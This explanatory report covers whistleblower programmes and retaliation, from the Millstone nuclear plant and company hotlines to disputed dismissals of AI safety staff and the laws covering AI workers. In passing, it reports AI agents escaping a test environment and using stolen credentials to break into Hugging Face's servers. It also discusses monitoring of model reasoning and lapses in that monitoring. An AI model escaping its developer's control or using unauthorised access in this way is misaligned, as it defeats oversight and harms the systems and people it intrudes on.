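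In 1997 the NRC still received more allegations about Millstone than about any other nuclear site. Its staff argued that this did not mean the programme was failing, because the company was urging employees to come forward. Travers (1999), in *Closure of Order Requiring Independent, Third-Party Oversight*, described a substantial decrease in allegations over the last four or five months of 1998, after the first reactor had restarted.

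Employees' average rating of their leaders also rose, from 4.7 to 5.8 on a scale of 1 to 8, in the year to November 1997. By April 1998, 88% of the programme's users whom the consultants contacted said they would use it again. The number of departments with serious problems fell from 33 to 9, but the company had meanwhile changed which departments it counted, so the fall is weak evidence of improvement.

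The case is limited as evidence because it covers a single site with no comparison plant. Employees also knew that their answers could affect whether the reactors restarted, and their jobs may have depended on a restart. The company tracked cases of alleged harassment and retaliation, and Travers saw no sign of a relapse in 1998, but nobody published a retaliation rate for the years before the order that could be compared with a later one. The consultants noted the "extraordinary level of resources" involved.

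Travers recommended ending the outside supervision in January 1999, though he warned of "some fragility" in the new arrangements. Commissioner Merrifield agreed, partly because the company had promised further independent audits (NRC, 1999).

The NRC now uses a milder measure at other plants. When workers tell its inspectors that they are reluctant to report problems, or allege retaliation, the NRC sends the owner a letter warning that a "chilled work environment" may exist, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists (2017), an American campaign group. In March 2016 the NRC sent one to the Tennessee Valley Authority about its Watts Bar plant. The owner has to respond, but the reactors keep running. A letter costs much less than the Millstone order but puts less pressure on managers, and the NRC has not shown how much such letters reduce retaliation.

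Nuclear workers have clearer protection than many other employees who raise safety concerns. Under guidance that the NRC used to review three alleged cases of discrimination at Millstone, telling a manager about a nuclear safety concern counts as a protected act, even if the employee has not gone to the regulator first.

### Company hotlines

Many companies let employees report misconduct by telephone or online, often through an outside provider. Managers may see a rise in reports as bad news. Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, tested this view using one provider's records of nearly two million reports from more than 1,000 listed US companies.

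Companies that received more reports later faced fewer lawsuits and paid less in settlements. In *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018), a summary of their own research, Stubben and Welch argue that a high volume of reports shows that managers are trying to deal with problems early, not that the company has more problems.

Stubben and Welch's finding that companies with more internal reports face fewer lawsuits is evidence against judging a company by its number of complaints, but it does not prove that hotlines prevent lawsuits. A company with fair managers may receive more reports because staff trust it, and fewer lawsuits because it treats people well. Installing a hotline at a company with vindictive managers would not produce either result. All the companies in the data already had a reporting system, so the study compared heavy use with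 light use, not companies with and without hotlines. It also did not measure how managers treated the people who called.

For *Paper versus Practice* (2020), Eugene Soltes, a professor at Harvard Business School, tested nearly 250 companies' hotlines by contacting them with questions about possible misconduct. About a fifth had some obstacle to reporting, such as a line that did not work or a company that never replied. The test did not measure whether companies retaliated against employees who used the hotlines.

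A working hotline may do harm if the organisation does not act on reports. *Internal whistleblowing systems without proper sanctions may backfire* (2023) describes a laboratory experiment on systems in which the organisation punishes misconduct only mildly and hesitantly, which its researchers believe is usual in practice. Employees who report a colleague and see him keep his job have taken a risk for no result, and the colleague may learn that he has little to fear. An experiment cannot show how often this happens in companies, but the English staff survey suggests that many employees already doubt that a report will change anything.

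### Policy, person or regulator

Of these programmes, the Millstone order has the clearest evidence of an effect. Within about a year, employees brought the company twice as many concerns without any drop in quality, and managers reversed a punishment that they might otherwise have defended. Guardians in England also received many more reports, but staff confidence in 2025 was about the same as before the Francis review. Just culture policies had no visible effect on the ratings meant to measure them. The evidence on hotlines covers the most organisations, but it is about how much employees use them, which depends on how managers behaved earlier.

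A likely reason for the difference is what managers stood to lose. A hospital manager who ignores a just culture policy loses nothing unless someone checks. A guardian can embarrass a manager or go to the board, but cannot impose a penalty. At Millstone, one badly handled dismissal could have delayed the restart of a reactor, so senior executives had a strong reason to prevent one. For years before it faced this pressure, the company had a concerns programme and had received several critical reviews, but little changed.

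The order also brought money, training and outside investigators, so the pressure alone does not explain the improvement. Few regulators can apply the same pressure. The NRC could keep the reactors shut because reactors need its permission to run and these were already out of service for technical reasons.

Any employer could copy Millstone's board, which reviewed punishments before they were imposed. When Wells Fargo's outside firm looked for retaliation against employees who had called the bank's ethics line, those employees had already lost their jobs. A board that meets before a dismissal can ask how the manager has treated others with the same record, and can block the dismissal. Millstone's board was made up of the company's own managers, and outsiders observed them. Without observers, a board might approve whatever managers proposed.

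Researchers could now better test the effect of guardians in England, because trusts give them very different amounts of time and the annual staff survey produces results for each trust. If some trusts cut their guardians' hours as the national office closes and others do not, researchers could compare how staff confidence changes in each group. To learn about retaliation itself, they would also need survey responses from staff who had raised a concern about what happened to them next.

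## Disputed dismissals at AI companies

At companies that build advanced AI, only a few people may know a new model's weaknesses, so an employee who warns about them can rarely stay anonymous. Since 2024, several employees at these companies have lost their jobs after raising concerns. Most worked for ChatGPT's developer, OpenAI, which denies that the concerns were the reason.

### The October 2026 dismissals at OpenAI

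In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, had escaped from a test environment. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the agents used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI then let two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examine its internal records of the incident. METR published its report in late August.

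On 1 October OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak studied how well people can monitor a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, and was METR's technical contact during the investigation. Balesni also worked on the investigation. He tested models for behaviour their developers did not intend, and was trying to get several AI companies to commit to keeping their models' reasoning readable. Wang co-led OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. She coined the term "pacing" for slowing the most advanced AI until safety work catches up. In July more than a thousand employees of AI companies, 394 of them at OpenAI, signed a petition calling for such a slowdown.

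The two sides agree on little beyond these roles and the fact of the dismissals. OpenAI first said the three had mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). About a week later it described a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It also said the three had broken its policies more than once, and not only in their work with METR (NPR, 2026, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*). By 9 October it had not said publicly what information it meant.

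On 8 October Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their version in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to the OpenAI bodies that oversee safety. Each also posted an account on X.

| Employee | Reason the employee says OpenAI gave | The employee's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | How he communicated with METR, with no details and nothing in writing | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow the policies of the time |
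| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | He kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from what he shared |
| Wang | Opening an executive's email | She had access for recruiting, had asked the IT staff to remove it, and reported the mistake within minutes |

These accounts differ from the disputes at Wells Fargo, where the bank cited lateness or a restructuring unrelated to the employee's warning. If Korbak's account is right, OpenAI told him that his contact with METR contributed to his dismissal, so nobody needs to prove that it did. The dispute would be about whether the company had authorised what he told METR. The letter's signatories wrote that OpenAI was still developing its policies for the investigation while it was under way, so the policies may have been less clear than OpenAI has said. A general confidentiality rule might still have covered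 his conduct, and OpenAI does not accept that METR was the issue.

Employers who keep changing their explanation for a dismissal tend to raise suspicion that the stated reason is a pretext. OpenAI's later statements added to its first one without contradicting it, but they were too general for outsiders to check.

The letter's signatories urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside auditors work inside the company, to preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and to set out how staff may work with outside safety organisations. They did not ask for their jobs back or for compensation. They also wrote that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. A research leader at OpenAI replied in a memo to staff that the company strongly agreed with the recommendations and did not dismiss people for raising concerns.

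Agreeing with the recommendations was easy for OpenAI. Continuing to give METR access would be good evidence about its commitment to outside checks but would not settle why it dismissed three people. The claim of a chilling effect is also hard to assess, because it comes from people who had already left. Comparing the number of internal safety concerns and staff contacts with outside researchers before and after 1 October would be more informative.

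### Personal phones and Signal chats

Later in October the Wall Street Journal reported on the inquiry behind the dismissals, and Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) summarised its findings. In September the news site The Information had published an article about Astra, a new OpenAI model whose design was said to improve performance but make its reasoning less visible to people. OpenAI treated the article as a possible leak and looked for the source.

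OpenAI's security staff called Korbak, Balesni and Wang into meetings in September and asked them to unlock their personal phones, then to show their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The company suspected the three of passing details of model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside AI safety researcher, partly in messages set to delete themselves. Greenblatt worked for Redwood Research at the time, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*.

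OpenAI had let Redwood, Greenblatt's employer, see internal records of the Hugging Face incident, so it had authorised some contact between its staff and Redwood. That does not mean it had authorised these chats or any discussion of model designs.

The three employees deny leaking to The Information and say they do not know who did. They argue that they had no motive, because the article undermined their efforts to get companies to limit designs like Astra's. This argument is plausible but not conclusive, since another opponent of the design might have hoped that publicity would stop it.

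The disappearing messages are weak evidence for either side. A company tracing a leak has reason to be suspicious when staff discuss work with an outsider in messages that delete themselves. But many people use the setting for privacy, and its use does not show what anyone wrote, which might even have cleared the three.

OpenAI had another reason to be strict about security. One of its engineers had been arrested weeks earlier, accused of bugging an executive meeting room. A company in that position might investigate any suspected leak aggressively, regardless of the suspects' views on safety. The same measures could still deter other employees from talking to outside experts, because few people want to hand their phone to their employer.

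In the opinion article *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch (2026) and two colleagues emphasise the timing of the dismissals. On 12 September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, welcomed the idea of giving outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. About two weeks later, OpenAI's president signed a White House accord that committed AI companies to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. OpenAI dismissed the three employees two days after that. Koch and his colleagues help AI whistleblowers and openly distrust OpenAI.

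The dates make OpenAI look inconsistent but do not show its motive. The leak inquiry seems to have begun before the accord, so the accord probably did not prompt it. Still, the dates suggest staff could have received conflicting signals about how freely they could talk to evaluators.

### The letter from House Democrats

On 29 October, 20 Democratic members of the House of Representatives, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to Altman about the dismissals. They asked him to promise not to dismiss whistleblowers who share safety information, and to answer 11 sets of questions by 13 November. The questions included what the three employees had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal. The lawmakers also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies.

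These questions address the main gaps in the public record, but a letter from individual members of Congress cannot compel an answer as a subpoena can. Casar wrote to OpenAI in August about the Hugging Face incident, and the company replied on 31 August. According to a follow-up letter published by the Office of Rep. Casar, the company cited a conference presentation, a blog post, technical reports and the assessments by METR and Redwood. A similar reply about the dismissals would be of little use, because neither side has published the key records.

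The lawmakers called the three "apparent whistleblowers". The Journal said they had campaigned inside OpenAI to keep the workings of its models open to scrutiny, which makes them safety dissenters. Whether they were also whistleblowers depends on what they told outsiders. An employee whom the company assigns to answer METR's questions is doing his job, but one who tells METR about a danger that managers want to hide is making an external report.

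In the October letter, the lawmakers also cited a New York Times report that two OpenAI employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face breach, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives reportedly replied that testing had to move quickly so that the models could ship on time. If this account is right, OpenAI had been warned about the kind of weakness that mattered in July and did not act.

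### Kim, Beiermeister and Aschenbrenner

Devin Kim, a former engineer at Elon Musk's AI company xAI, sued the company in a California state court. Kim alleges that he repeatedly complained to supervisors that xAI was neglecting safety while developing its chatbot, Grok. He says the company fired him in September 2025, before he was due to give its leaders a presentation on safety, according to Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026). The suit became public in June 2026, months after a global outcry over people using Grok to produce undressed images of others.

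The outcry makes Kim's concerns look more serious, but it is not evidence about why he lost his job. The timing of his presentation would support his claim only if managers decided to dismiss him after they learned about it. A complaint filed in court contains only the plaintiff's allegations, which the court has to test against the employer's records.

Ryan Beiermeister, a vice president, led product policy at OpenAI. The company dismissed her in early January 2026, telling her that she had discriminated against a male colleague on the basis of sex, according to Wall Street Journal sources cited in Newser's *OpenAI Fires VP Who Wasn't on Board With 'Adult Mode'* (2026). She called the accusation "absolutely false". Before her dismissal, she had opposed a planned ChatGPT feature that would let adults generate erotic text. She doubted that OpenAI could reliably block child-exploitation content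 or keep minors away from adult material.

OpenAI praised her work and said that her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised. Other staff and members of the company's advisory council on wellbeing also objected to the feature, and OpenAI can cite their objections as a sign that it tolerated opposition. That argument would be stronger if some of them had been as senior and as persistent as she was. The discrimination claim is also less connected to her safety work than OpenAI's complaint against Korbak was to his, so investigators could examine it on its own evidence.

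Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's superalignment team, which was looking for ways to control AI systems more capable than people. In April 2024 OpenAI dismissed him and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. Silicon UK reported that the dismissals followed an internal investigation. The Decoder reported that it was unclear what the two had allegedly leaked.

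Aschenbrenner said on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast that he had shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, after removing anything sensitive. He had also written a memo criticising the company's security and given it to board members. He said OpenAI told him that the memo was why it had dismissed him instead of giving him a warning. OpenAI told the New York Times in July 2024 that the concerns he had raised did not lead to his departure.

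The blogger thezvi cautioned in *OpenAI #8* that the podcast gives only one side of the story. If Aschenbrenner's account is accurate, OpenAI had two reasons for dismissing him, and the leak allegation could be true without explaining the severity of the punishment. The contributing-factor test addresses this situation, but it applies only under particular statutes.

### Resignations in protest

Many more safety researchers have left AI companies by choice. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's superalignment team, resigned in May 2024 and said that the company had put products ahead of safety. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left a month earlier, told Fortune (2024) that the wider departures were uncoordinated and that people were "individually giving up". In September 2026 a researcher left Anthropic, partly because of the Hugging Face hack, and publicly warned about the risks of AI.

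These resignations are evidence that some well-informed people distrusted their employers' approach to safety. They are not retaliation, because nobody punished the employees for speaking. The loss of equity that OpenAI's exit agreements threatened in 2024 was different, because it could have punished people who criticised the company after leaving.

News coverage can obscure the difference between employees who were dismissed and others who raised concerns. KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week* grouped Beiermeister's dismissal with a researcher's resignation over ChatGPT's advertising and an engineer's post about the threat AI posed to jobs. All three had expressed alarm, but only Beiermeister had been dismissed.

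Dismissal is harder to distinguish from resignation when managers make someone's work impossible and the person then resigns. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer who opposed the Challenger launch, left his employer that way. Anyone counting cases at AI companies would have to ask people who resigned whether they had lost duties, access or computing resources after raising safety concerns.

### Why the cases give no rate of retaliation

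Like the public cases in other industries, these cases do not show how often companies retaliate. Six people say they lost their jobs after raising a concern, or seven if Izmailov raised one, but nobody has published how many employees raised concerns and kept their jobs.

Six of the 13 people who signed the Right to Warn letter in 2024 withheld their names, which suggests that some of them feared consequences. But the letter can't be used to estimate how common that fear is among employees, because people who sign such a letter are likely to be more worried than their colleagues, and those who are most afraid may not sign even anonymously.

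The July 2026 petition on pacing is more helpful to OpenAI. Its signatories included 394 OpenAI employees, so support for slowing down was not unusual there and is unlikely to have been enough on its own to get Wang dismissed. But the petition does not show whether staff feel safe objecting to a particular decision by their own managers.

A useful survey would ask all safety and engineering staff at several companies, including recent leavers, whether they had noticed a serious risk, whom they had told, and what happened next. An outside body would have to run it, because employees worried about leak inquiries may not trust an anonymous form from their employer. That body would also need to publish response rates. If 30% answered and 40% of those feared reprisal, the share among all staff could be anywhere from 12% to 82%, depending on how many of those who did not reply also feared it.

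### How the cases compare with known predictors

| Employee | Role | Whom the employee told | Subject of the concern | Employer's stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak, Balesni and Wang | Safety staff | Managers, and outside researchers | Whether people can still monitor advanced models, and how fast to build them | Mishandling sensitive information |
| Kim | Engineer | Supervisors | Neglect of safety at xAI | Not given in Kim's account |
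| Beiermeister | Head of product policy | Colleagues and managers | Sexual content and the safety of children | Sex discrimination |
| Aschenbrenner | Safety researcher | Managers, board members and outside researchers | Security of the company's research | Leaking |

The cases match several predictors in the Australian survey. The concerns were serious, most challenged choices that senior managers were responsible for, and the dismissals over information involved contact with outsiders. This match is weak evidence of retaliation, though, because journalists choose cases for much the same reasons. A technician dismissed after complaining about server-room ventilation would probably not have made the national news.

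The Australian finding on outside contact also fits Korbak's case poorly. It concerned investigations that went outside the organisation, usually after an internal report. In Korbak's case, OpenAI brought METR in, and at least some of his contact with METR was part of an assigned task.

Near and Miceli's theory of dependence makes conflicting predictions about these cases, so they are a poor test of it. People who understand how to monitor an advanced model are scarce, so the theory implies that OpenAI would be reluctant to lose three of them. But it also predicts that managers will resist objections to an activity they depend on, and OpenAI had a lot to gain from Astra's design.

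Retaliation is also hard to identify because safety researchers raise concerns as part of their job, so almost any dismissal of one will follow a safety concern. Suppose a company employs 300 safety staff, nearly all of whom have objected to something in the past year, and dismisses 4% of its workforce annually for ordinary reasons. About 12 safety staff would then lose their jobs after raising a concern, without any retaliation. If the company dismissed 24 safety staff, about 12 dismissals would need another explanation. To make that comparison, a researcher would need the company's dismissal rates for safety staff and for engineers of similar rank.

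### What evidence could settle the disputes

The most useful evidence would be how each company treated other employees who did the same thing. OpenAI could show how many staff had discussed work with outsiders in disappearing messages and how it responded. Its account would be much more convincing if it had dismissed salespeople or product engineers for the same conduct.

Suppose the company found 20 employees who had broken the same rule equally badly. Five of them had campaigned against the Astra design, and the company dismissed three of those five. If it had picked three of the 20 at random, the chance of choosing only campaigners would have been 10 in 1,140, or about 0.9%. This would be much weaker evidence of retaliation if the three had shared more sensitive information than the others.

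The comparison would also mislead if the company had searched only the phones of safety staff, because then every offender it found would work on safety. An investigator would have to ask whose phones the security team checked, how it chose them, and whether it gave everyone who knew about Astra's design the same scrutiny.

Dated records could answer other questions. For Korbak and Balesni, the key documents are the rules on contact with METR and Redwood that applied during the summer, and any message in which a manager approved or questioned that contact. For Wang, the IT department's records should show whether and when she asked for her access to the inbox to be removed. They might also show whether other assistants or recruiters had kept similar access after they stopped needing it.

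An investigator could check whether the discrimination complaint against Beiermeister came before her objections to the adult feature, who examined the complaint, and how OpenAI had punished similar conduct by other executives. For Kim, useful evidence would include his appraisals from before he first complained and the date xAI decided to dismiss him. Aschenbrenner's case allows a rare comparison, with Izmailov. If the two had leaked similar material and Izmailov had never criticised the company, his dismissal would suggest that OpenAI punished leaks regardless of the person's views.

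Who made each decision also matters. A dismissal by a manager whom the employee had criticised is more suspicious than one by a panel that knew nothing of the dispute. But even a neutral panel can reach the wrong decision if it relies on a file the manager assembled. The jurors in Trevor Murray's case against UBS faced the same difficulty when they asked whose knowledge of his complaints counted.

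Companies often say little about a dismissal to protect themselves and the employee's privacy, so their silence is not proof of pretext. OpenAI could still give each of the three employees a written explanation identifying the rule, the date and the information involved, which the employees could choose to publish. A lawsuit such as Kim's can also require an employer to hand over relevant records, though some may stay confidential if the case settles.

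## What protects AI company employees now

An AI company employee who is fired after warning of a danger has a legal claim only if some law covers the warning. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) has protected some warnings about catastrophic dangers since January 2026, and European Union law has protected people who report breaches of the EU's AI Act since August 2026. The US Congress also has three proposals for a national law. None of these laws or proposals would protect an employee who tells a journalist about a release that is dangerous but lawful.

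### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) regulates "frontier developers", companies that have trained or begun training a general-purpose AI model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million, including affiliates, are "large frontier developers" and have more duties. According to *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI, the only publicly known frontier developers in January 2026 were OpenAI and xAI, and only OpenAI was large. The act does not protect employees of a company that stays below the computing threshold, even if its model is equally capable.

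The act's main protection goes to a "covered employee", someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Such incidents include harmful theft of a model's weights, and deaths or injuries after a developer loses control of a model. LawAI notes that the definition could include everyone who works on information security, or only the few people who handle catastrophic risks, and that a court may have to decide. The act leaves out contractors, although AI companies often hire them to test models.

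A covered employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a "catastrophic risk". This means a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or destroys more than $1 billion of property. The incident must also involve the model in one of these ways:

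- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight
- escaping the control of its developer or user

A model that helps a person plan and direct an attack on a power grid falls outside this list, no matter how many people might die. The dangers to children that Ryan Beiermeister raised at OpenAI very probably fall outside it too.

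The employee may report to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem. A large developer must also let covered employees report anonymously inside the company. It must update the reporter every month on what it has done, and share the reports every quarter with its directors and officers, except any whom a report accuses. Employees often stay silent because they believe nobody will act, and the monthly updates address that belief.

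SB 53 does not forbid a company from trying to identify who used the anonymous channel, and if only a small safety team may use it, managers may guess. A good-faith belief is enough to use the channel, but an employee who sues over retaliation needs reasonable cause for that belief. Someone could therefore use the channel properly, lose their anonymity, and have no claim under SB 53.

SB 53 uses the same contributing-factor test as Sarbanes-Oxley and sets the same high bar for the employer's defence. A court can also order the company to stop or reverse the retaliation before the trial. To get this order, the employee needs to show only reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law. The judge must consider the chilling effect on colleagues, and an appeal does not suspend the order. Such an order could be the act's most valuable remedy, because retaliation cases can take years,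 as Trevor Murray's did.

The penalty for retaliation under SB 53 is small. LawAI puts it at up to $10,000 per violation, compared with up to $1 million when a large developer breaks the act's other rules. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in $10,000 roughly every ten minutes. A lawsuit by the employee is the larger threat to the company. SB 53 leaves other California remedies in place, so a dismissed employee could probably also sue under the public policy exception and ask for punitive damages.

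*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments to SB 53 had narrowed the group of eligible employees and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. The narrower eligibility matters more for retaliation, because the fine punishes failures such as not publishing a safety framework. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* criticised the act for lacking a proper time limit and set of remedies. That gap is less serious, since general California law fills much of it. *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* (Ganz and Koch) argued that the state could make up for many of the act's weaknesses by interpreting it generously.

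From January 2027, the Attorney General must publish a yearly summary of reports from covered employees. Those totals will be the first official figures on reporting at AI companies, but the act does not require figures on what happened to the people who reported.

### State and European laws on lawbreaking

California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, protects employees in every industry who reasonably believe they are reporting a violation of the law. It gave AI safety staff little protection when few laws governed AI safety. SB 53 changed that by turning some of the companies' voluntary practices into legal duties.

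SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its own published framework, and any employee, including a salesperson or an office manager, may report a breach to the government without having to estimate how many people might die. For example, the framework might require a test for biological weapons risk before every release, and managers might skip the test to meet a deadline. The same applies if the company misleads the public about catastrophic risk or hides a critical safety incident that it had to report. LawAI treats this protection as the act's major success, and it probably covers more people than the catastrophic risk provision does. However, a company can reduce what its staff may report by promising less in its framework.

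New York's law covers contractors and former employees. It also protects warnings about dangers when no law is broken, and a danger to one person can be enough. An evaluator in an AI company's New York office may therefore have better protection than a colleague with the same job in San Francisco. Employees in New York generally have to make a good-faith effort to tell the employer before going to a public body, with exceptions for cases such as an imminent and serious danger.

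In the European Union, the 2019 whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises the most capable models, opened a confidential online reporting channel in November 2025. The directive also protects contractors, and whistleblowers' relatives who work in the same field and might face retaliation for the report. LawAI considers the lack of similar protection for relatives a weakness of SB 53, because spouses in the San Francisco area often both work in AI.

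To be protected, an employee in the EU must still have reasonable grounds to believe that the company broke a rule. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, so a reckless release may be a breach. Fewer dangerous practices are therefore lawful in Europe than in the United States. The directive does little for an evaluator who works in California, even if the company sells the model in Europe.

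### The federal proposals

Senators Chuck Grassley and Chris Coons introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792) in the U.S. Senate in 2025, with four other senators from both parties. It would cover current and former employees and contractors at companies of any size. Grassley said that too many people in AI feel unable to speak up (Office of Senator Coons, 2025). Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* explains that Congress has often written whistleblower laws for one industry at a time, including nuclear power and airlines.

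The bill protects employees who report a breach of federal law connected with AI, a security weakness that could let someone steal advanced AI technology, or a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. They may report to a regulator, the police, a member of Congress, a supervisor or a colleague with power to act.

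Since 1978, Congress has protected federal employees who report a "substantial and specific danger." Courts consider how likely the harm is, how soon it could happen and how serious it would be. In 2003 Teresa Chambers, chief of the US Park Police, told the Washington Post that accidents had increased on a parkway after patrols fell from four officers to two. The Interior Department dismissed her. In 2010 a federal appeals court held that her warning met the standard, and the following year she won an order for reinstatement. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) rightly concludes that the standard does not require a catastrophe.

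The federal standard would still treat some AI risks awkwardly. Suppose one evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that a model's bad medical advice will kill ten people within a year. Another thinks there is a 1% chance that a model will help someone release a pathogen that kills 10,000. The first warning fits the federal standard well but falls outside SB 53. The second fits the kind of harm that SB 53 describes, but an employer could argue that it is too speculative for the federal standard, even though its expected death toll is 20 times higher (100 compared with 5). Judges would have to decide how far severity can make up for low probability, and Chambers's case gives them little help because it concerned a road with known accidents.

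Sayidali and colleagues apply the bill to the Hugging Face incident of July 2026. An employee who had warned the government that OpenAI's agents might break out of their test environment could not have been sure of protection. SB 53 covers escapes from control, but only if the employee reasonably feared harm on the scale the law defines as catastrophic. The employee could have argued for protection much more easily under S. 1792.

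The bill's wording has a weakness that its supporters could still correct. It protects reports about a *failure to respond* to a danger, but an employee who warns a manager for the first time does so before the company has had a chance to respond. An employer could argue that the bill doesn't cover this first warning, although a court might reject so narrow a reading.

The bill's other weakness is its short deadline for complaints. Employees must complain to the Labor Department before they can sue, and the bill adopts the airline whistleblower law's procedure, which gives them 90 days. The bill's own six-year limit applies only to the later lawsuit. Sarbanes-Oxley also began with a 90-day deadline, and many employees lost their cases because they missed it.

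Under the bill, an employee who wins would get the job back with the same seniority, twice the lost pay with interest, and compensation, including legal fees. If the Labor Department had not decided within 180 days, the employee could ask a federal court for a jury trial. No contract could waive these rights or force the dispute into arbitration first. AIWI, an advocacy group for AI whistleblowers, supports the bill but wants it to protect more kinds of people.

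In June 2026 Grassley and Coons offered nearly identical text as an amendment to the defence bill that Congress passes every year. The Congressional Record (2026) lists the amendment as "ordered to lie on the table", which means senators have not voted on it but may take it up later.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) is a discussion draft by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Its remedies match those of S. 1792, but its definition of an "AI violation" covers only breaches of federal law. The draft also protects any disclosure that falls under two paragraphs of the law for federal employees, one of which includes disclosures about substantial and specific dangers. Lawyers could dispute whether this extends the right to AI workers or only restates it for federal employees, though one added sentence would settle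 the question.

The House draft would also bar states from specifically regulating the development of AI models. That could remove SB 53's duties on developers and perhaps its whistleblower provisions, while leaving California's general whistleblower law in place. Employees could then report breaches of the draft's federal safety rules, but might lose protection for warning of a catastrophic danger that breaks no rule. A separate Senate draft would also override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*), but it would impose a duty of care on AI companies. A dangerous release might then break federal law, in which case even a whistleblower definition limited to lawbreaking would protect many more warnings.

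| Proposal | Would it protect warnings about lawful dangers? | Last recorded step |
|---|---|---|
| S. 1792 | Yes | In committee since May 2025 |
| Amendment to the defence bill | Yes | Filed in June 2026, with no vote |
| House draft | Unclear | Published in June 2026 for discussion |

The entry for S. 1792 comes from Bill Sponsor's tracking page, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), which showed no further action on the bill a year later. Twenty-two groups have urged the committee's chairman to support the bill (Senator Grassley's office, *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*). By mid-October 2026, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed their own versions of the defence bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). The two chambers still had to agree on a final text. If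 this Congress does not pass a bill before its term ends on 3 January 2027, the bill lapses and supporters would have to reintroduce it.

### What the companies promise

OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024, a few months after the dispute over its exit agreements. The policy bans retaliation, offers an anonymous hotline and confirms that staff may report to government agencies. Anthropic made its commitments in the 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets conditions for building more powerful models. Staff can anonymously report violations of the policy to a designated officer, and serious reports can go to the board. Anthropic also promised not to use non-disparagement terms to stop people from raising safety concerns publicly.

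xAI wrote in its 2025 risk management framework that employees could take concerns about imminent threats to public safety to government agencies. Google DeepMind and Meta staff have general codes of conduct, which ban retaliation and direct employees to managers, personnel staff or a helpline. These codes were written for a whole corporation and concern misconduct more than disagreements about whether a model is safe.

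OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have also signed the safety chapter of the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, which Meta declined to sign. The chapter treats a ban on retaliation against people who inform the authorities about serious risks as a sign of a healthy safety culture.

Each company normally has its own staff or directors investigate a concern. The company's lawyers owe their duty to the company, and an executive who receives a report may have approved the decision it is about. Anthropic's route to the board reduces this conflict of interest but does not remove it, since directors also have an interest in the next release. None of these published commitments lets an outsider reverse a dismissal.

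OpenAI dismissed three safety staff in October 2026, when its policy was already in force. The White House accord of September 2026 is no firmer than the companies' policies. As Koch and his colleagues point out, President Trump called the accord's commitments "morally binding", so employees cannot enforce them in court.

### An evaluator with four people to tell

Suppose a safety evaluator at a large developer in San Francisco finds that a new model gives novices expert help in making a dangerous pathogen. Her managers have run every test in the company's framework, described the results honestly and decided the safeguards are good enough. The release is lawful, but she thinks the safeguards will fail and hundreds of people could die.

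| Whom she tells | California law now | S. 1792, if Congress passes it | EU law, if she worked in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her manager | Protected under SB 53 | Probably protected | Protected if she reasonably believes that the release breaks the AI Act |
| An outside evaluator | Not protected | Not protected | Normally not protected |
| A regulator | Protected if she goes to the Attorney General or a federal authority | Protected | Protected on the same condition |
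| A reporter | Not protected | Not protected | Protected only if she believes there is a breach and official channels have failed or the danger is urgent |

Whether SB 53 protects her depends on how many people she expects the model to injure. If she expected 30 injuries instead of hundreds, she would lose that protection at every step, and the general law would not help because the company has broken no rule. In New York, she would still be protected if she reported the danger to her manager or a public body.

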